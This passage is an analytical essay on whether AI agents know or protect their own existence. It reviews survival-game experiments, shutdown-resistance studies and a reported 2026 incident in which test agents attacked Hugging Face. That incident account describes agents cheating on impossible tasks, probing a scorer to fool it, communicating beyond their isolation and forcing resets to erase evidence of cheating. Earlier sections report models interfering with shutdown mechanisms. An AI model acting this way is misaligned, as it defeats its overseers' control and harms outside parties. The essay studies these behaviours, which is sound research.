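None of the five levels concerns hardware. Reasoning about one's future existence comes closest, but a model could do this while thinking only about its developer's decisions. It might expect the company to retire it if it gives bad answers, but not know that a fire in a data centre could also stop it.

Even the evidence about identity and deployment is disputed. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole ability and applied outside the laboratory. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Of the six studies assessed on this point, three supported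 situational awareness and three, including the Situational Awareness Dataset, counted against it. Stricter scoring changed the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

The main difficulty they identify is telling self-knowledge from memorisation. A model may know which company trained it in the same way that it knows the capital of Peru. A better test question would be about something that changed after training, such as which of two servers is running the model today, because the model would have to work out the answer from evidence.

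### Hunger and poison in a simulated world

Researchers can also observe how models act when threatened. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight models control agents on a 30 × 30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching an energy source added 50. In the prompt, they wrote that an agent whose energy fell below zero would die and disappear from the world, but they didn't tell the agents to survive.

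In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Each could share its energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. The researchers then repeated the test with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt. In another test, an agent had to collect a treasure on the far side of a poison zone, and the prompt warned that stepping into the zone would soon kill it.

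| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |

When the path was safe, every model went for the treasure every time, except GPT-4o-mini, which did so half the time.

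Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials, so the results are more mixed than Masumori and Ikegami suggest when they conclude that the models show survival instincts nobody programmed. The averages and spreads in the paper fit six trials per model and condition, so GPT-4o's 83% attack rate is five attacks out of six. If the additional sentence had no effect, a drop from five attacks to one, or a larger one, would still happen by chance about 4% of the time.

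The poison also deterred the strongest models least. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead in every trial. An agent whose only goal is the treasure has no use for survival after collecting it, so going ahead doesn't necessarily show indifference to death. The warning was that the agent would die "soon", and it might have been trying to reach the treasure before then.

A larger problem is that only a character dies in this experiment. When the character runs out of energy, the model that controlled it keeps running, as does the model's hardware. A model that understood its hardware perfectly would have no reason to treat an empty energy score as a threat to itself. The prompts also encouraged the models to write as living creatures would. Each agent was asked to describe its "thoughts and feelings", and its status report listed its parent, its descendants and its age in "steps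 survived".

Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's calmer behaviour in the "game" as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a real survival instinct rather than game strategy. But a model that adapts its behaviour to the kind of story it seems to be in would show the same change. Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of advice and stories about getting food and staying alive, and leave open whether the models have formed goals or are matching patterns.

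### When a task conflicts with being stopped

In other experiments, the agent itself faces shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises an evaluation from the same year in which leading models had tools, an unfinished task and a mechanism that would shut them down. Some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish the task.

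There are at least three possible explanations for such behaviour. The agent may want to keep running, it may want to finish its task, or it may have misunderstood which of its instructions took priority. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, looked for the cause in an environment that Palisade Research had designed and in which it had reported shutdown resistance. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When the team added to the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted.

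This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, at least in this model and environment, but weaker evidence that the original instructions were ambiguous. Suppose engineers tell the delivery robot to deliver ten parcels, and to let a technician switch it off if one arrives. If the robot sees the technician and drives away, it has disobeyed a fairly clear order. Adding an instruction that ranks shutdown above delivery might still change its behaviour, because it gives the robot a stronger reason to stop.

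Some critics add that Omohundro predicted his chess robot would avoid shutdown to finish a task, so they consider "task completion" a form of instrumental self-preservation. The disagreement is then about how general the behaviour is. An agent might resist shutdown only because it would interrupt the current task, or it might have learned in training to keep itself running whenever it can. Varying the timing of the shutdown would help to distinguish these explanations.

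| When the shutdown comes | Agent that wants to finish its task | Agent that wants to keep running | Agent that misread its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task is finished, priority unclear | Resists | Resists | May resist |
| Before the task is finished, shutdown has priority | Complies if it values obedience more than the task | Complies if it values obedience more than running | Complies |
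| After the task is finished | Complies | Resists | Complies |

An agent may resist shutdown because it has a general wish to keep running, because it wants to finish its task, or because it misread its instructions. Shutting it down after the task is finished distinguishes the first explanation from the other two. To distinguish those two from each other, researchers could train the goal into the agent instead of stating it in the prompt, so that there would be no competing instruction to misread.

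*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* reports on a very small model that chooses between KEEP and STOP in made-up shutdown scenarios, and warns that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive or intention to preserve itself. The paper also mentions that Potter and colleagues (2026) studied models that act to preserve another model. A drive to keep itself running wouldn't obviously lead a model to preserve another, but a general reluctance to let AI systems end, perhaps learned from stories, would explain both behaviors. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", based on only two studies, both with limitations on all three of their measures.

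Even clear resistance to shutdown would reveal little about what an agent knows about its hardware. To resist for the sake of its task, the agent only has to predict that the task will remain unfinished if a certain command runs. It could learn this as a fact about the command, much as the delivery robot could learn that trips through the loading bay sometimes end all further reward.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to learn

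In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. While experiments show how agents react to a shutdown staged by researchers, this incident gives some indication of what agents try to find out about their circumstances without being asked to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

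About 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

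METR judged that the main motive for the attack was to understand this scorer. It had AI systems label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were labeled as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. None of the seven categories concerned survival or hardware. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

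The agents' circumstances included the scorer that would decide what their work was worth, and their beliefs about it were wrong. They spent days trying to fool a check on how they reached their answers, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

The agents also tried to learn when and how their runs would end. They tracked their remaining budgets and told one another how much was left. When a test might crash the agent running it, coordinators looked for an agent with little budget left, since it would lose the least. Similarly, the dangerous shortcut made sense for the delivery robot when it had one job to do, but not when it had twenty.

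Some agents also planned for the time after their run ended. They expected submitting a final answer to stop their run, and a few arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board afterwards. One reasoned that it would never see the result but that sending the information would be altruistic. These agents could represent a future in which they had stopped and other agents were still working, whereas AIXI can't plan this way because its formula gives it a choice at every future step.

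The clearest case of agents investigating their own vulnerability involved resets. Occasionally an agent's container crashed and restarted, which also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but messages on the shared board survived. METR found an agent reasoning about messages it had evidently written but didn't remember sending.

One agent asked the others whether they had seen such a reset and what had triggered it. An early theory was that the containers had run out of memory, but agents abandoned it after others reported resets without heavy memory use. Another agent thought the resets came at regular intervals, but its prediction of the next wave failed. To collect better data, one agent then set up a process that posted to the board at regular intervals, so the others could tell from the last message when a reset had happened. Some agents also saved copies of their notes on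 the board.

The delivery robot's log would end with the flood. These agents partly solved that problem by keeping their log elsewhere and letting others read it.

The agents could also learn from each other's failures. At another agent's urging, one volunteered to try to force a reset on itself and promised to report back. It never did, and METR found that its transcript ended just after the attempt. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. After that, the agents were more careful about forcing resets.

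The agents did this research mainly because they hoped a reset might make an impossible task possible or erase evidence that they had cheated, rather than to survive. Several were willing to end their own runs if the result would help the others. One agent delayed a promised test because its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, then decided to go ahead. Another had a very large budget left but reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR couldn't establish what happened in that case.

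We would expect this from agents that value running for the score they might get. Once an agent believed that the scorer would disqualify it, it had little to gain by continuing. A strong general drive to keep running should have made such volunteers rare. But other agents pressured them, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may not have volunteered through calculation alone.

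The agents' self-knowledge also had large gaps. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an unexpected outside process probably killed them, partly because METR hadn't seen agents discuss a time when many would run out of budget together.

All of this concerns runs and containers. An agent whose container has crashed can no longer act, but the network that chooses its actions normally runs on other machines, and METR describes no attempt to learn about those. This is weak evidence that the agents had no interest in them. METR ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans or helping peers, but none for reasoning about hardware or survival. It also relied on AI systems to read most of the material, and they made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they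 were reading about. In addition, OpenAI removed some details about the resets from the published report.

### Knowledge that came from human text

When one of the volunteers was preparing a risky test, another agent told it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". The word comes from video games, where it means that a character who dies cannot come back, so no agent had to invent the idea in order to plan.

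Language models learn from human writing, including computer manuals, reports of power failures, stories about machines that resist being turned off, and research papers on whether AI systems will resist shutdown. So a model could know that it runs on breakable hardware without ever having needed that knowledge for a plan. The fact that it has this knowledge is therefore not evidence that planning produces it.

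The order in which the abilities appear also suggests inheritance. Models discuss shutdown fluently but forecast their own actions, success and costs poorly. *The Reasoning Trap* likewise places self-prediction above reasoning about one's future existence. If self-knowledge came from planning, we would expect models to become good at predicting their own behaviour before they learned much about their own end, since such predictions improve almost any long plan. Models seem to have most of the self-knowledge that people write about, but less of the kind that only their own record could supply.

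According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering*, Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But this training rewards answers that people like, not successful long plans. The evaluations were also questionnaires, so a model may have learned to express this preference without acting on it.

The resets at OpenAI are a more complicated case. The agents surely learned concepts such as crashes, memory errors and backups from text. They could not have learned the timing of the resets that way, and they investigated it because it mattered to their plans. This supports a limited version of the motivation claim, that agents with inherited concepts will sometimes use them to study their own interruptions. It doesn't show that an agent without those concepts would have formed them.

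An experiment could separate the two sources by varying both the training text and the planning. Researchers would train some models on ordinary text and others on text that didn't mention computers, AI or shutdown. They would then train half of each group on short tasks and half on long ones, in a simulated world with twelve identical boxes. One box would represent the computer that runs the agent, and damage to it would make the agent's choices more random. Finally, the researchers would introduce an unfamiliar danger and see which agents protected the box that represented their computer.

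| Training | If text is the source | If planning is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, short tasks | Protects the box | Does not |
| Ordinary text, long tasks | Protects the box | Protects the box |
| Filtered text, short tasks | Does not | Does not |
| Filtered text, long tasks | Does not | Protects the box |

The informative groups are the ones that combine ordinary text with short tasks or filtered text with long tasks. The danger has to be new because agents can learn to avoid a familiar one from rewards alone. For example, Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy learned to disable its off switch with no text to learn from and no representation of the computer it ran on.

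The agents would also need evidence to learn from, such as minor damage that they survive and the chance to see what happens to other agents whose boxes break. The short-task and long-task groups should see the same amount of this evidence, since otherwise the long-task agents might know more simply because they had been in the world longer. The researchers would have to judge the agents by their actions, because models trained on filtered text might have no words for what they had learned.

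Filtering the training text would be the hardest part. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes resistance to shutdown among its target behaviours and gives a list of 32 forbidden keywords, from "power off" to "cease to exist". A filter based on that list would remove a sentence about pulling the plug, but not a story about a ship's computer that sings slower and slower until it stops. Even a filter that caught every description of a machine being shut down would leave many descriptions of people dying, from which a capable model might work out what had been removed. Removing those too could make the model so much worse at everything that its failure to protect the box would prove nothing. The researchers could partly control for this by removing an equal amount of unrelated text from the comparison models' training data.

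A cheaper experiment would leave the training text unchanged and give agents an invented dependence that the text doesn't describe. For example, an existing model could act in a simulated town where its choices become more random whenever somebody damages a particular statue. Researchers would measure how often agents look for the connection and how often they discover it, before and after training on short or long tasks. Because the agents would already have learned the general idea that minds depend on physical things, the experiment would test only whether planning makes an agent look for its own weak point, not whether planning could lead an agent to the idea that it has one.
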